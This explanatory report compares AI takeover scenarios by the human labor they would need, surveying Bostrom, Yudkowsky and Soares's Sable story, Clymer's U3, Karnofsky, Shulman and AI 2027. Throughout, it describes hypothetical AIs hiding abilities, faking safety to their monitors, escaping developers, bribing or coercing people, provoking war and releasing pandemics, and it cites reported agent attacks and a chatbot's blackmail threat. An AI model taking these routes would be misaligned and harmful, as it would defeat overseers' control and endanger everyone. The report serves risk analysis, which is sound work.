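# How much human labor different AI takeover scenarios require

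## What human labor means in a takeover scenario

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems gain lasting control over humanity's future against human wishes. Researchers have described many ways it could happen, and these scenarios differ greatly in how much human labor they require. In some, a single AI system needs almost no human help. In others, an AI employs many people until robots can replace them, or governments and companies surrender control through their own institutions, with officials and managers doing the work.

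No takeover has happened. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), some experts consider a takeover implausible, while others think it likely enough to deserve attention. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded 19 experimental studies in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* and judged loss of control "weakly plausible", which is a grade for the quality of the evidence, not a probability. Their evidence only covers systems up to mid-2025, and they excluded cases in which people gradually hand over control.

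### Takeover, misalignment and speed

Policy documents more often speak of "loss of control", which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with control very costly or impossible to regain. Takeover is a narrower idea. A system that copies itself onto outside servers and then does nothing has escaped control, but it doesn't govern anything. A takeover must also be lasting. Uuk and colleagues describe a scheme by Stix and colleagues that grades incidents by severity and persistence: "deviation" is low on both, "bounded" loss of control is severe but can be interrupted, and "strict" loss of control is severe and persistent. Only strict loss of control could count as a takeover.

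Some writers use "takeover" more narrowly still. In Cold Takes' *Without specific countermeasures*, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra uses it to mean "a possibly violent uprising or coup by AI systems". The wider sense also includes scenarios without an uprising, in which AI systems whose goals people would reject gradually come to make the most consequential decisions. The choice of definition considerably affects a count of workers, because the people involved in a gradual shift are only doing their jobs, not taking part in an uprising.

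A misaligned AI is one whose goals conflict with what its developers or users intended. Uuk and colleagues point out that sufficient safety measures might still keep such a system under control. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) refers to misaligned agents that have already tried to hack government websites and outside companies. Those incidents fall far short of a takeover, but they do mean that misaligned AI, the first requirement for one, exists.

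People commonly compare takeover scenarios by how suddenly AI capabilities jump, whether one system or many end up in control, and what goals the systems have. In "fast" scenarios, capabilities jump suddenly. In the best-known one, described in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, a single system becomes far more capable than people at everything while the world around it still looks much like today's. In "slow" scenarios, AI improves step by step while companies and governments put it to work.

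For counting labor, however, the speed of the takeover is more useful than the speed of AI progress. In a fast takeover, the decisive step takes days to months, while in a gradual takeover, control shifts over years through production, institutions or both. Slow AI progress can lead to a fast takeover, and fast progress to a gradual one. In the second part of Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like*, AI systems improve slowly and spread through society for years, and then a crisis sets off a rapid cascade of failures after which people cannot regain control. In Andrew Critch's "flash economy", several systems become superintelligent within months, but people lose the power to oppose them only in the second year, once people depend on the machine economy.

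Other papers make much the same distinction between fast and gradual takeovers, using different terms. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) contrasts "decisive" loss of control, an overt and quick takeover, with an "accumulative" kind, in which threats and weaknesses build up until something triggers the loss of control. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes the gradual case within a firm, where AI systems come to supervise whole departments and supply chains, and people lose control "through a series of small, apparently sensible decisions". Loss of control can also be active, meaning the AI works against human oversight, or passive, meaning people let oversight lapse. This distinction is easily confused with speed, but a takeover lasting ten years could involve either.

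The speed of a takeover affects how the AI gets human labor because it changes the AI's starting position. In a fast takeover, the AI usually has to seize power from a weak position, with whatever people it can reach in the time available. A gradual takeover begins with people giving AI systems power, along with the staff that come with it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) argues that models of gradual change are unrealistically simple if they ignore how a society takes up technology. Such models can leave out the labor that technology needs.

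### Three stages

Any takeover scenario can be divided into preparation, seizure of control and upkeep. During preparation, the AI gathers the money, hardware, information and perhaps helpers it needs. Seizure is the step after which people can no longer take control back. Upkeep is the work, after the seizure, of keeping the AI's chips, power supply and buildings running and replacing them as they wear out.

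*Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group summary of a chapter of Bostrom's book, divides a takeover in a similar way, into four phases. First, researchers build an early AI that helps to improve itself. The AI then becomes the main force behind its own improvement. Next, it prepares covertly, making a long-term plan and pretending to be nice. Finally, it carries out the plan openly. The first three phases are preparation and the last is seizure. The summary has no phase for upkeep, which is a real gap, because it adds that the AI might kill the humans at the outset to remove opposition. An AI that did so would lose everyone who had been running its power stations, and could survive only if it were already what Cotra calls self-sufficient, meaning that AI systems and machinery could survive and multiply if every human died.

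A takeover can need far more people at one stage than at another. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) cites the Chilean military's overthrow of President Salvador Allende on 11 September 1973 as a precedent for sudden takeover, and suggests that an autonomous, misaligned AI might one day orchestrate something similar by remote coordination. That would replace the work of the plotters but would not by itself replace the work of the soldiers. A takeover on this pattern would therefore need few people during preparation and a great many during the seizure, though perhaps only for days.

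A seizure carried out entirely by machines would reverse those proportions. It would need no people during the seizure but could still need a large upkeep workforce afterwards. *Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization*, a page on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about AI extinction risk, guesses that AI could "piggyback on human infrastructure" until it developed something better. On that view, the upkeep workforce already exists, with wages and managers in place, so the AI would only have to keep those workers, not recruit them.

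In a gradual takeover, the stages overlap. The first part of Christiano's *What failure looks like* has no discrete moment at which the loss of control becomes irreversible, so no date separates preparation from seizure, and the same employees may work through all three stages without changing jobs. The division is still useful because one can ask, at any date, which people the AI's growing power depends on and which people its survival depends on.

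### Four kinds of worker

People who do an AI's work differ in what they know and in their motives. A hired proxy is someone who acts for an AI only because they are paid, whether or not they know they are working for one. Someone who takes an errand from an AI through an online platform is a hired proxy, even if the errand is harmless and the AI is well behaved.

An accomplice knowingly helps an AI gain power. In Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined*, Holden Karnofsky lists abilities that Bostrom imagines an advanced AI having, including generating vast wealth for itself "or any human allies". Such an ally need not be paid. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives some reasons a person might want to weaken human control over AI: malice, a belief that less human control would be better, or an emotional attachment to an AI system that makes restrictions on it seem cruel.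 How common these motives are is very uncertain.

A coerced worker acts under threat. According to the same report, an early version of one chatbot told a user, "I can blackmail you, I can threaten you, I can hack you". This shows that a system can produce threats nobody intended, but not that anyone would obey them. To get labor this way, an AI would need a victim who believed the threat, and probably some means of carrying it out.

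The last kind is the ordinary employee of a lawful firm that an AI directs, and examples already exist. Andon Labs has put AI agents in charge of shops and cafés. Fortune (2026) reported that when one café needed a barista, the lead agent advertised the job, screened résumés, interviewed candidates by phone and made offers. SFist's *New boutique in SF's Cow Hollow is completely run by AI* (2026) reported that the agent at the company's San Francisco shop hired two people without telling them in their interviews that an AI would be their only boss. Yet Andon Labs employs and pays them, so they have a human employer they can complain to or sue.

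That last fact separates the employee from the hired proxy. The same San Francisco agent also tried to hire a painter through a contractor platform, but made a mistake in the country menu and searched in Afghanistan, according to PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI*. A painter who took that job would have been closer to a hired proxy, with a single task and little knowledge of the client. Nobody suggests that the shop is part of a takeover, but it shows both forms of work under one AI manager.

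A person can move from one of these kinds to another. A hired proxy who works out what the errands are for must then stop, report it or carry on, and one who carries on becomes an accomplice. Some people who matter to a scenario belong to none of the four kinds. For example, a technician at an electricity company with human managers takes no direction from any AI, but if the AI's data centers depend on the technician's work, the technician is part of the upkeep workforce and should be counted.

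### Four measures and a worked example

This report compares takeover scenarios on four measures of human labor. Peak headcount is the largest number of people working at one time. Duration is how long the AI needs them. Skill here means how hard a worker would be to replace, which could take a week of training or ten years. The last measure is whether the workforce must be hidden, meaning that the people working toward the takeover must keep their shared purpose or employer secret.

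This last measure applies to the workforce and not to the AI's intentions, which may be hidden even when the workforce is not. *What's an example of how ASI takeover could occur?*, published by MIRI, a research institute that warns of extinction by artificial superintelligence (ASI), argues that an ASI would avoid giving its developers or the world any cause for concern until it was confident that a first strike would succeed. This would give the ASI a reason to hide its plan, but not to hide a factory that makes a respectable product and where nobody knows of any plan.

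Suppose an AI needs 10,000 people for five years. They could be factory workers openly employed by a lawful company that follows the AI's instructions, or secret recruits who each know that the organization has a purpose outsiders must not learn. Peak headcount and duration are the same in both cases. Now suppose that a fifth of the workers leave each year (an illustrative rate) and the employer replaces them. That means 2,000 people leave annually, so after five years 20,000 people have worked for the employer and half of them have left.

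For the factory, this is an ordinary personnel problem. It advertises for replacements, trains them and carries on, and its former workers can talk freely because the job was never secret. After the five years, the secret organization has 10,000 former members, as many as it has current ones, and they still know what they learned there. It could not advertise for their replacements, and it cannot take those who talk to court. There is separate evidence on whether an organization of that size could stay hidden at all.

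The factory is vulnerable in ways that the secret recruits are not. Its address is public, inspectors can enter it, a court can freeze its accounts, and an alarmed government can quickly close it. Its workers also know one another and can strike together, which is difficult for recruits who don't know each other's names. An AI can therefore rely on open employment only while the authorities tolerate it, while secret recruitment works only if they never find out.

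### Why the number matters

Every person an AI needs can refuse, fail, talk or attract notice. Refusal has the clearest historical record. During South Korea's constitutional crisis of 2024, various military commanders refused orders, and Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* says they probably prevented a greater catastrophe. An AI may also need people's goodwill to fix its own mistakes. SFist reports that the San Francisco agent forgot to schedule anybody for its shop's opening day and got one of its two employees to come in at the last minute.

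A raw count of workers can still mislead. The commanders in Seoul could refuse because they understood the order. A courier with a sealed parcel or a machinist making ordinary motors doesn't know of anything to refuse or reveal, so a thousand such workers may be less of an obstacle to an AI than a dozen people who know what they are part of. Replaceability also matters, because one irreplaceable specialist has more power to stop the work than a large staff whom the employer could replace within a month.

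Governments still depend on bureaucrats and soldiers, who can refuse or delay unlawful orders. Forethought is concerned that this check would disappear as AI systems took over those jobs. The same change would reduce the number of people needed for a takeover, so an estimate for any scenario holds only for a given level of automation.

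## Scenarios that need few or no people

The lowest estimates of human labor come from writers who expect an AI to invent its own automation. In their scenarios, the AI designs a technology that multiplies without workers, such as self-replicating machinery or engineered organisms, instead of waiting for companies to build enough robots. It needs people only for the physical tasks that come before the technology works. These writers claim that a sufficiently capable AI would find such a technology, but they mostly don't claim to know what it would be.

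### Why a capable AI might need so little help

Bostrom's argument in his book starts from a list of "superpowers", including strategizing and economic productivity. *Superintelligence 8* explains that an ability counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilization. An AI with a superpower in technology would by definition be better at inventing than all human laboratories combined, so it would have little use for human researchers. However, the definition covers only inventing, and someone or something would still have to build the inventions.

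*Superintelligence* (2020), a reader's summary of the same chapter, quotes Bostrom's description of the AI as "strongly superintelligent" by the end of its self-improvement, before its covert preparation begins. The AI therefore has all its abilities before it needs help from anyone outside the laboratory that built it. Bostrom doesn't say how many people each phase requires, but one can infer a rough estimate. The developers unknowingly work for the AI until it does most of its own improvement, it may use a few people during the covert preparation, and it needs nobody in the open phase.

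Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, argues more concretely in *AGI Ruin* that an AI with enough cognitive power and a reasonable channel to the outside world, such as internet access, could easily reach "overpowering capabilities independent of human infrastructure". To show that AI isn't limited to what humans know, he cites AlphaZero, which surpassed everything people had learned about Go after about a day of playing the game against itself. He also expects a smarter system to learn more than people do from the same evidence. His main physical premise, that molecular-scale machines could be extremely powerful, relies on earlier analyses of what physics permits.

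In Yudkowsky's illustration, the AI orders custom biological material from commercial suppliers, then bribes or persuades one person, who doesn't know an AI is involved, to do a simple laboratory task. This produces a microscopic factory that builds more advanced machines, which copy themselves using sunlight and air and eventually kill everyone at once. Yudkowsky calls this a "lower-bound model", meaning that a superintelligence could do at least this well. If he is right, such an AI would need at most about one recruit.

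MIRI likewise expects any period in which an AI needs people to be brief. One reason is that by then companies will probably have handed control of much infrastructure to AI or to systems that an AI could hack. Another is that, in MIRI's view, a superintelligence could build things that at least match what living organisms can do. Algae can double their population in less than a day on sunlight, and trees make bulk material largely out of air.

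Self-replication is important to the argument because it breaks the usual link between output and workers. To double its output, an ordinary factory has to hire more people or buy more machines, which other people make. A machine that copies itself needs people only until the first copy works. If one gram of such machinery doubles every day and doesn't run out of energy or raw material, there will be about 1,000 tonnes of it after 30 days and more than a million tonnes after 40, no matter how many people worked on the first gram.

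An engineered disease saves labor by spreading on its own, so it can replace soldiers, but it can't replace builders or maintenance workers. The two longest stories in this group rely on a disease, and both involve far more human workers than Yudkowsky's short illustration.

### The people behind a single order

Yudkowsky counts one person, but his illustration also implies a supplier's staff, who accept the order, make the material and pack it, and a courier who delivers it. Other people run the payment system and the internet connection. An order like this might involve 10 to 30 people, although that range is an inference, not Yudkowsky's figure. Only the person in the laboratory would be a hired proxy. Nearly everyone else would be an ordinary employee who serves the AI as one customer among many and spends minutes or hours on the order.

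These employees are easy to overlook because none of them needs persuading, but they can still stop the plan. *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?*, a page on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, suggests that governments could require DNA synthesis laboratories to check that they aren't making anything known to be dangerous. The page claims only that such measures would make the world "a little more secure", and a check for known dangers might well miss a new design. But the proposal does show that a supplier could refuse an order, a possibility left out when only one recruit is counted.

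In some versions of the argument, the AI doesn't need the recruit either. *AGI Ruin* includes the case of an AI whose developers have authorized it to build molecular machinery. This AI would have a laboratory and trained staff working openly from the start, so it would use more people than the AI in the first illustration, even though it would hire nobody.

### Yudkowsky and Soares's story

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, tell a much longer story in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). A fictional company called Galvanic runs its new AI, Sable, on math problems for 16 hours, using 200,000 graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most AI. The book estimates that a person would need 14,000 years to think as many thoughts, if each unit of Sable's reasoning were worth one English word, so thinking is the first kind of labor Sable no longer needs from people. The video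 channel AI in Context quotes this passage in *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

According to SuperSummary's study guide to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Galvanic's own engineers then do an essential job for Sable by training it further on its solutions. Sable has shaped those solutions so that later copies will cooperate with one another and hide their abilities. Corporate customers run those copies on their own networks. None of these people knows about the plan, and Sable hasn't recruited any of them.

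Sable recruits people later in the scenario. It steals a copy of itself and gains access to 2,000 GPUs through some mix of theft, fraud, blackmail and diverted computing capacity. Over the next two months it earns money as a remote freelancer, runs social media accounts through human proxies, gives software tools to criminal organizations, bribes researchers and pays for work at foreign laboratories. It also uses a human intermediary to place advanced robots in a remote barn. Later, an engineered disease escapes from a research institute, where a researcher's AI had led him to believe he was making a cure. Several distracted or misled people around him unknowingly help it spread.

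SuperSummary gives no total for these helpers, so the following figures are inferences. Counting one person for each singular role and two for each plural one gives a minimum of about ten, but an operation this varied would more plausibly involve hundreds.

Including upkeep probably raises the count to millions of people, because Sable still depends on everyone who keeps the world's power stations and data centers running. It therefore wants a disease that lets it choose whom to save. Six months after the outbreak, a tenth of humanity has died, and the survivors are using every GPU in the world to run a smaller version of Sable that designs their treatments. Factories later produce humanoid robots to replace workers who die. Sable relies on this workforce until three years after it leaves Galvanic, when it becomes superintelligent and, within about a week, develops molecular factories. These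 lead to self-replicating machines that may double every hour.

Yudkowsky and Soares don't take this as evidence that an AI needs a large workforce. In *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, on the book's website, they explain that they chose "an especially slow and comprehensible scenario". Galvanic could have told Sable to improve itself as much as possible, and the story could have gone almost straight from the first night to superintelligence, without the proxies, the criminal organizations or the years of dependence on human workers.

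It would also remove the androids, the barn and the laboratory contacts, which Sable had collected before it began its molecular experiments. Somebody or something would still have to carry out the first experiments. The book compares predicting the outcome to playing Stockfish, a very strong chess program. A player can't foresee its moves but can be confident of losing. The comparison is reasonable for predicting who wins, but it is less helpful for counting labor, because a chess program begins with a full set of pieces, while the resources an AI would start with are in dispute.

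### Clymer's story

*How AI Takeover Might Happen in Two Years*, a story by AI safety researcher Josh Clymer, gives the most detailed account of the workers. Clymer calls the story his worst nightmare and not a prediction, and he warns that his guesses about the details are "probably wildly off". The AI, U3, belongs to a fictional company called OpenEye, whose most secret research unit employs fewer than twenty people, one of the few headcounts Clymer gives.

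U3 leaves the company with the help of one insider, an informant for Israeli intelligence who obtains a compressed copy of U3. Within months it is also running in Chinese and Russian data centers, where government employees operate the servers. It earns money through remote jobs, trading and scams, and spends the proceeds on computing power equal to 10,000 H100s, a type of Nvidia data-center chip. Technicians would have to install and power that hardware, though Clymer doesn't mention them.

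Most of the preparation takes place in laboratories. U3 sets up several biotechnology companies with real employees and a real board. The employees think they are looking for a cure for Alzheimer's disease. Young workers wear headsets that film everything they see, and U3 tells them what to do through earbuds. This assumes that detailed remote instructions can replace training, which researchers have since begun to test on novices. Clymer doesn't give the size of the staff. If there were three to five laboratories with 10 to 50 people each, the total would be 30 to 250, which is again an inference.

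To seize power, U3 tricks the United States and China into a war. It plants false intelligence through hacked messages, blackmailed aides to Chinese officials and an unsuspecting American informant, until each country expects the other to attack. A faked order to a naval officer then starts the war, in which the two militaries use up much of their equipment. The soldiers and sailors don't work for U3, so they don't count as part of its workforce, but U3 would have faced stronger opposition if they hadn't fought each other.

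An engineered pandemic follows, apparently released from 20 separate places. Clymer doesn't explain who or what released it. If people did, there were at least 20 of them, possibly unwitting couriers. U3 also prepares hidden bases on every major continent and stocks them with machinery and weapons. Building and supplying those bases could take more workers than the laboratories, but the story contains no construction crews.

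After the strike, U3 needs people more than before. Members of criminal groups and cults, whom it has protected from the disease, assemble equipment by hand in its bases. They begin as accomplices but soon become coerced workers, because U3 watches them constantly and anyone who talks about rebellion disappears. Some governments surrender in exchange for medicine, which gives U3 more labor. By January 2027, only 3% of the world's population is alive, or about 240 million people if the starting population is eight billion. Robots outnumber human laborers by 2031, and only then can U3 do without its human allies. The takeover itself takes about two years, but U3 depends on human workers for more than four years after the pandemic begins.

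The more detailed of these four accounts involve more people. Bostrom's phases imply hardly anyone beyond the developers, Yudkowsky's one-paragraph illustration has a single recruit, and both full-length stories have large workforces that last for years. The short versions may leave out work that a real AI would need done. Defenders of the argument would reply that human authors can only write down human methods, and that a superintelligence would find shorter ones. Clymer accepts much of this reply, and tells skeptical readers to remember the difference between a blogger writing on a Sunday afternoon and the AI he is trying to describe. But he also wanted to avoid an ending in which a superintelligence wins by unexplained means, so he had to describe the means, and the ones he described need people to carry them out.

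### The digital stage in 2026

All four accounts begin on computers, and some real evidence now supports this stage. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that about 700 OpenAI agents had joined an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face in July. So an AI could plausibly break into another company's systems without first recruiting human hackers, and many agents can take part in the same intrusion.

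This makes the first few months of the Sable and U3 scenarios easier to believe. The channel AI in Context similarly argued that more capable versions of existing technology might be enough for a dangerous scenario. Its retelling of Sable's story replaced several of Sable's invented features with ones closer to current language models.

The Hugging Face attack shows very little about physical action. The agents could reach their target through a network, so they did not need to handle materials, run an experiment or build anything. People maintained the computers the agents ran on, so the agents did not have to support themselves either. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that each step from an initial failure to an existential outcome requires its own evidence, because support for one step does not automatically support the whole pathway. The attack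 is evidence about a break-in, but the low-labor scenarios depend much more on what happens in the laboratory afterwards.

### Whether experiments would slow the AI down

The most direct objection is that nobody can design a new kind of machine by thought alone. *Making Nanobots isn't a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence* grants that an AI might need much less data than people do, but points out that it would still need some. Only new experiments can show how tiny machines would interact with one another and with their surroundings. If those experiments take years, the AI will need laboratories, supplies and staff for that long, and one person doing one task will no longer be enough.

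Some critics doubted that even a superintelligence could predict how proteins fold, and Yudkowsky answers them by pointing to AlphaFold 2, the Google DeepMind program that later did it well. This is a fair reply to anyone who thought the problem required impossible amounts of computing, but a weaker one to the objection about experiments, because AlphaFold 2 learned from protein structures that scientists had already determined in laboratories. An AI could use that data without hiring anyone, but no comparable collection exists for machines that nobody has built.

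AlphaZero is a limited example for a similar reason. The rules of Go are completely known, so a computer can play millions of games against itself and trust every result. *AGI Ruin* concedes that an AI couldn't learn to build nanotechnology through a million failed attempts, because they would cost too much, so the ability would have to carry over from cheaper training in other fields. *Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence* argues instead that an AI improving itself in an isolated data center would get better at its tests without becoming similarly capable elsewhere, and that ability in other fields depends largely on practice and data from the real world. If that is correct, experiments would delay the superintelligence as well as its inventions.

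The holders' best reply is that a few experiments could be enough if each one rules out many possibilities. *AGI Ruin* notes that one bit of information, the answer to a yes-or-no question, can eliminate at most half of the remaining possibilities. With a million possible designs and experiments that always split them evenly, 20 answers would be enough to find the right one, since 2^20 is slightly more than a million. If each experiment took three days and depended on the previous result, the search would take 60 days.

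Real experiments seldom divide the possibilities so neatly, and the calculation fails if the million designs don't include the right one. Still, it shows why the number of experiments human scientists have needed is a poor guide to how many a much better scientist would need. The time each experiment takes is harder to reduce, because the experimenter's intelligence doesn't change how fast cells grow or materials react.

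Yudkowsky and Soares do not deny that some physical tests would be necessary. In *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, another page on their book's website, they argue that the resulting delay "probably would not be much hindrance to a superintelligence". They also argue on the website that intelligence allows faster and more informative experiments. They use algae as proof that microscopic, solar-powered, self-replicating factories can exist. Algae do show that such factories are physically possible, but not how quickly anyone could design a new one, since algae evolved over a very long period.

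In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee disagree more about the timing than about the physics. Cotra can imagine superintelligent systems directing people and robots in laboratory research until they produce small, self-replicating, partly biological machines, and she thinks it is hard to show that this is very unlikely. Lee accepts that enough intelligent AI would probably find a way eventually, but he thinks it might require a new technological paradigm and take decades. He compares the problem to flight, where engineers have built aircraft that outperform birds in some respects but are nowhere near building a bird.

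The low-labor scenarios rarely include a timeline that could settle this disagreement. *Contra EY*, a reply to Yudkowsky, notes that he never explicitly states one, although he implies that events would move too quickly for people to respond. *The missing half of AI futurism debates*, by the AI trends research group Epoch AI, recommends choosing a specific technology, assuming a certain number and speed of AI workers and the physical equipment they control, and then estimating how long development would take. It says almost nobody is doing this. It is reasonable to think that a superintelligence would need fewer experiments than people do, but without such estimates there is little basis for saying whether the work would take it weeks or decades.

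In Clymer's scenario, U3 replaces many tests with simulations and finishes the main development in about four months. Many of its experiments still take days, and Clymer describes this waiting as its biggest bottleneck. U3 keeps its laboratories open and staffed throughout those months.

### Automated laboratories

An AI that must run experiments could avoid employing people by using an automated laboratory, where robotic equipment carries out experiments that software has specified. In principle, the AI could choose a test, start it and read the result without anyone's help. Both full-length stories include this kind of automation. Sable encourages biology laboratories to adopt robotic automation and software with AI built in. U3 buys devices that mix and measure tiny amounts of liquid, which allow it to run thousands of tests in parallel.

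U3's laboratories still have workers, who move cartridges between machines, look after the laboratory animals and supply the video that lets U3 see what is happening. The devices greatly increase the number of experiments per worker. An outside supplier may also have to deliver materials and repair the equipment, which takes people who are as easy to overlook as the staff who filled Yudkowsky's order.

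Lee expects much the same pattern in industry generally. He thinks it will usually be cheaper to automate 95% to 99% of a job with specialized machines and hire a person for the rest than to build a robot that can do everything. Applied to a laboratory that once needed 100 people, his figures would leave between one and five. An AI could probably recruit that few without much trouble, particularly if the work looked legitimate. But a laboratory with two employees stops when both are ill, and each of them may see more of the process than one member of a large staff would. The workers in Clymer's scenario do notice that an experiment has gone badly wrong, but they take it for a failed attempt at a cure.

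Removing the last few workers requires robots that can handle whatever the specialized machines can't. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes a company whose robots build and operate its laboratory equipment, which helps it keep a weapons program secret. People at the company, not an AI, intend the harm, but the labor required would be the same in either case. The laboratory can run without staff only because the industry has spent years building capable robots. In the scenario, humanoid robots can do almost any human job by 2027, and robot fleets mine and manufacture enough to produce more robots by 2029.

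## Scenarios that employ people until robots replace them

Critch and Tsimerman's unstaffed laboratory depends on robots that a whole industry has spent years building. In a second group of scenarios, people build those robots for the AI. It openly directs a large human workforce, often paying good wages, and much of what they make is robots and factories that can produce more robots. The AI stops needing people only when the machines can do everything its survival depends on. Writers in this group assume less about invention than Yudkowsky does, since the AI can begin with existing technology, but their scenarios require far more people.

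### An AI no smarter than people

Holden Karnofsky's essay on Cold Takes gives the basic reason an AI might take this route. He thinks AI systems could defeat everyone even if they were only about as capable as people, because there would be so many of them. Training an AI takes far more computation than running it, so the company that trained the first human-level system could use the same computers to run a huge number of copies. Karnofsky assumes 10^30 calculations for training and 10^14 calculations per second for each copy. The computation used for training could therefore run one copy for 10^16 seconds (roughly 300 million years), or 300 million copies for about a year. That many copies would equal around 6% of the world's working-age population.

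The copies could do any job a person can do from a computer, but they couldn't carry anything, and people could still switch off the servers they ran on. Karnofsky therefore thinks the AIs would want a headquarters, a property where they could safely run servers and factories and build robots or military equipment. Human allies would rent the servers and buy the land in their own names. The AIs might win these allies over by deceiving them, threatening them or truthfully promising to treat them well afterwards.

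Karnofsky doesn't say how many people this would take, but his account includes two different groups. Allies who knowingly front for an AI, either as accomplices or under coercion, would have to keep quiet, and there might not be many of them. In a version where people have deliberately created very few AIs, one escaped AI recruits "a few human allies", who look like ordinary investors renting servers for financial trading. The people who manufacture the robots would be a much larger group. Karnofsky suggests that they could be "unwitting", and that the robots could contain back doors, or hidden ways for an AI to take control. Presumably these workers would be employed by ordinary manufacturers and would have no secret to keep.

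The essay is more convincing about the number of AIs than about what they could build. Three hundred million remote workers could design a lot of machinery, but Karnofsky doesn't estimate how many people would have to assemble it or how long that would take. He assumes that the AIs want to overthrow humanity and will coordinate, because he is asking only whether they could succeed.

### Waiting while people build

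In *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, a 2023 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, independent researcher Carl Shulman considers what an AI could do before there are many robots. It could steal money online and use it to hire people, including criminals, under false pretenses. Shulman thinks this could pay for some physical actions, but that even tens of billions of stolen dollars wouldn't build a military on a national scale. An AI that acted this early would have to rely on methods that need more knowledge than manpower, such as hacking or biological weapons.

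If AI systems waited, they might not have to recruit anyone. In this scenario, they have already taken control of the software that people use to monitor and correct them, so they appear to be safe. Governments and companies keep building chip factories, computers, robots and automated weapons with the AI systems' help. They may hurry, because a country that stayed out of the expansion would be helpless against a rival that joined it. Eventually, a largely automated military disobeys an order from its government.

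The employers here are real companies and states, and the workforce is everyone in the industries they are expanding. Shulman doesn't give a total, but in the first part of the conversation, Patel's *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*, he put the chipmaker TSMC's staff at more than 70,000 and Nvidia's chip designers in the low tens of thousands. Together, these two AI hardware suppliers already had at least 80,000 workers in 2023. The workers would know what they were making and for which customers, but not that an AI intended to use it against them. The AI wouldn't have to deceive any of them individually.

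Waiting also protects the AI. Giant server farms are limited in number and easy to identify, and people could physically destroy them until the AI either controlled society or had machines that could survive without human help. As long as the AI seemed useful, people would keep supplying those servers with what they needed.

In a later podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, Shulman says he expects AI to first manage human workers and machines more efficiently, and then make robots to replace the manual workers. An industrial robot costs about $50,000 to $100,000, and he thinks one with good enough software could replace several factory workers. Once the industry has grown greatly and improved its technology, he expects a robot to pay for itself in well under a year. If he is right, employers would have a strong commercial reason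 to replace people, regardless of the AI's goals.

### Millions of workers in special zones

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) tells a story with specific dates that follows this order of events. In its "race" ending, a fictional American company called OpenBrain keeps using an AI that its own safety researchers suspect of working against them. By mid-2028 a successor, Agent-5, is far more intelligent than any person. It convinces the US military that China is developing terrifying new weapons, while Chinese AIs make the same claim about the US in Beijing. Both countries then create special economic zones, where the government waives most regulations and an AI plans production.

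Investors put trillions of dollars into the zones, and people who have lost their jobs to AI move there for very high pay and company shares. Agent-5 uses smartphones and augmented-reality glasses to instruct them in every detail of building factories. The zones make some consumer goods and weapons, but mostly they build more manufacturing capacity. By the end of 2028 they produce a million robots a month.

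The workers know that an AI manages them, and the military buildup is public, but they don't know that Agent-5 wants the robots for its own purposes. *AI 2027* doesn't say how many people work in the zones. If there were five million (an illustrative figure) and each robot could do one person's job, the end-of-2028 production rate of a million robots a month would be enough to replace them all in five months. In the story, people realize by late 2029 that they are obsolete. A few niche industries still trade with the robot economy, while everyone else pretends to do their old job or lives on a generous basic income. The large human workforce therefore lasts about 18 months at most.

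The AI in *AI 2027* kills nearly everyone in mid-2030, after robots have replaced the workers it needed for upkeep, so it needs no captives afterwards. According to *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on co-author Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, a misaligned AI could move against people as early as 2030 because by then it would have automated enough of the economy to survive without them. Clymer's U3, by contrast, attacks first and then relies on surviving humans for more than four years.

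In a September 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo said that a company with superintelligence would at first pay "millions of people" to work in its zones and factories. They wouldn't need to know anything about construction, because the AI would watch through each worker's phone, explain where every part went and correct mistakes as they happened. Kokotajlo calls such a worker a "moist robot", and his interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, describes the role as temporary in her summary. If such coaching worked, individual workers would be easy to replace, so one person's refusal would hardly matter, though a strike by the whole workforce could still stop construction.

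Kokotajlo expects companies to convert car factories to make robots, much as American factories switched from cars to bombers during the Second World War, but about five times faster. The factor of five is a guess, and Kokotajlo admits that there is no actual data on this. He reasons that if Elon Musk can build up industry twice as fast as other leading industrialists, a superintelligence should be at least twice as fast as Musk, and so at least four times as fast as the others. But Musk's record may have causes other than his management, and some delays, such as a shortage of machine tools, don't depend much on who is in charge.

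### Three stages of an industrial explosion

Kokotajlo and his co-authors say they basically agree with a short section on the industrial explosion in an earlier Forethought report. An industrial explosion is accelerating growth in which automated factories build more automated factories. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note published soon after *AI 2027*, covers the same transition. Forethought divides the explosion into three stages.

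The first stage is AI-directed human labor. Forethought expects AI to master office work before robots master manual work, partly because records of how people do office tasks are plentiful, while data on physical tasks is expensive to gather. Manual workers might wear cameras and microphones so that an AI could advise each of them in real time. The AI would also help run whole factories better and coordinate many people on complicated projects. This stage could start soon after AI became capable enough, since it doesn't require better robots. The stage ends because there is a limit to how efficiently people can work, even with perfect instructions.

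In the second stage, fully autonomous robot factories, machines would gradually take over the physical work. People would keep the tasks at which they still had a strong advantage until robots surpassed them at everything. A group of factories would together need to be able to make every machine they contained, but no single robot would have to copy itself.

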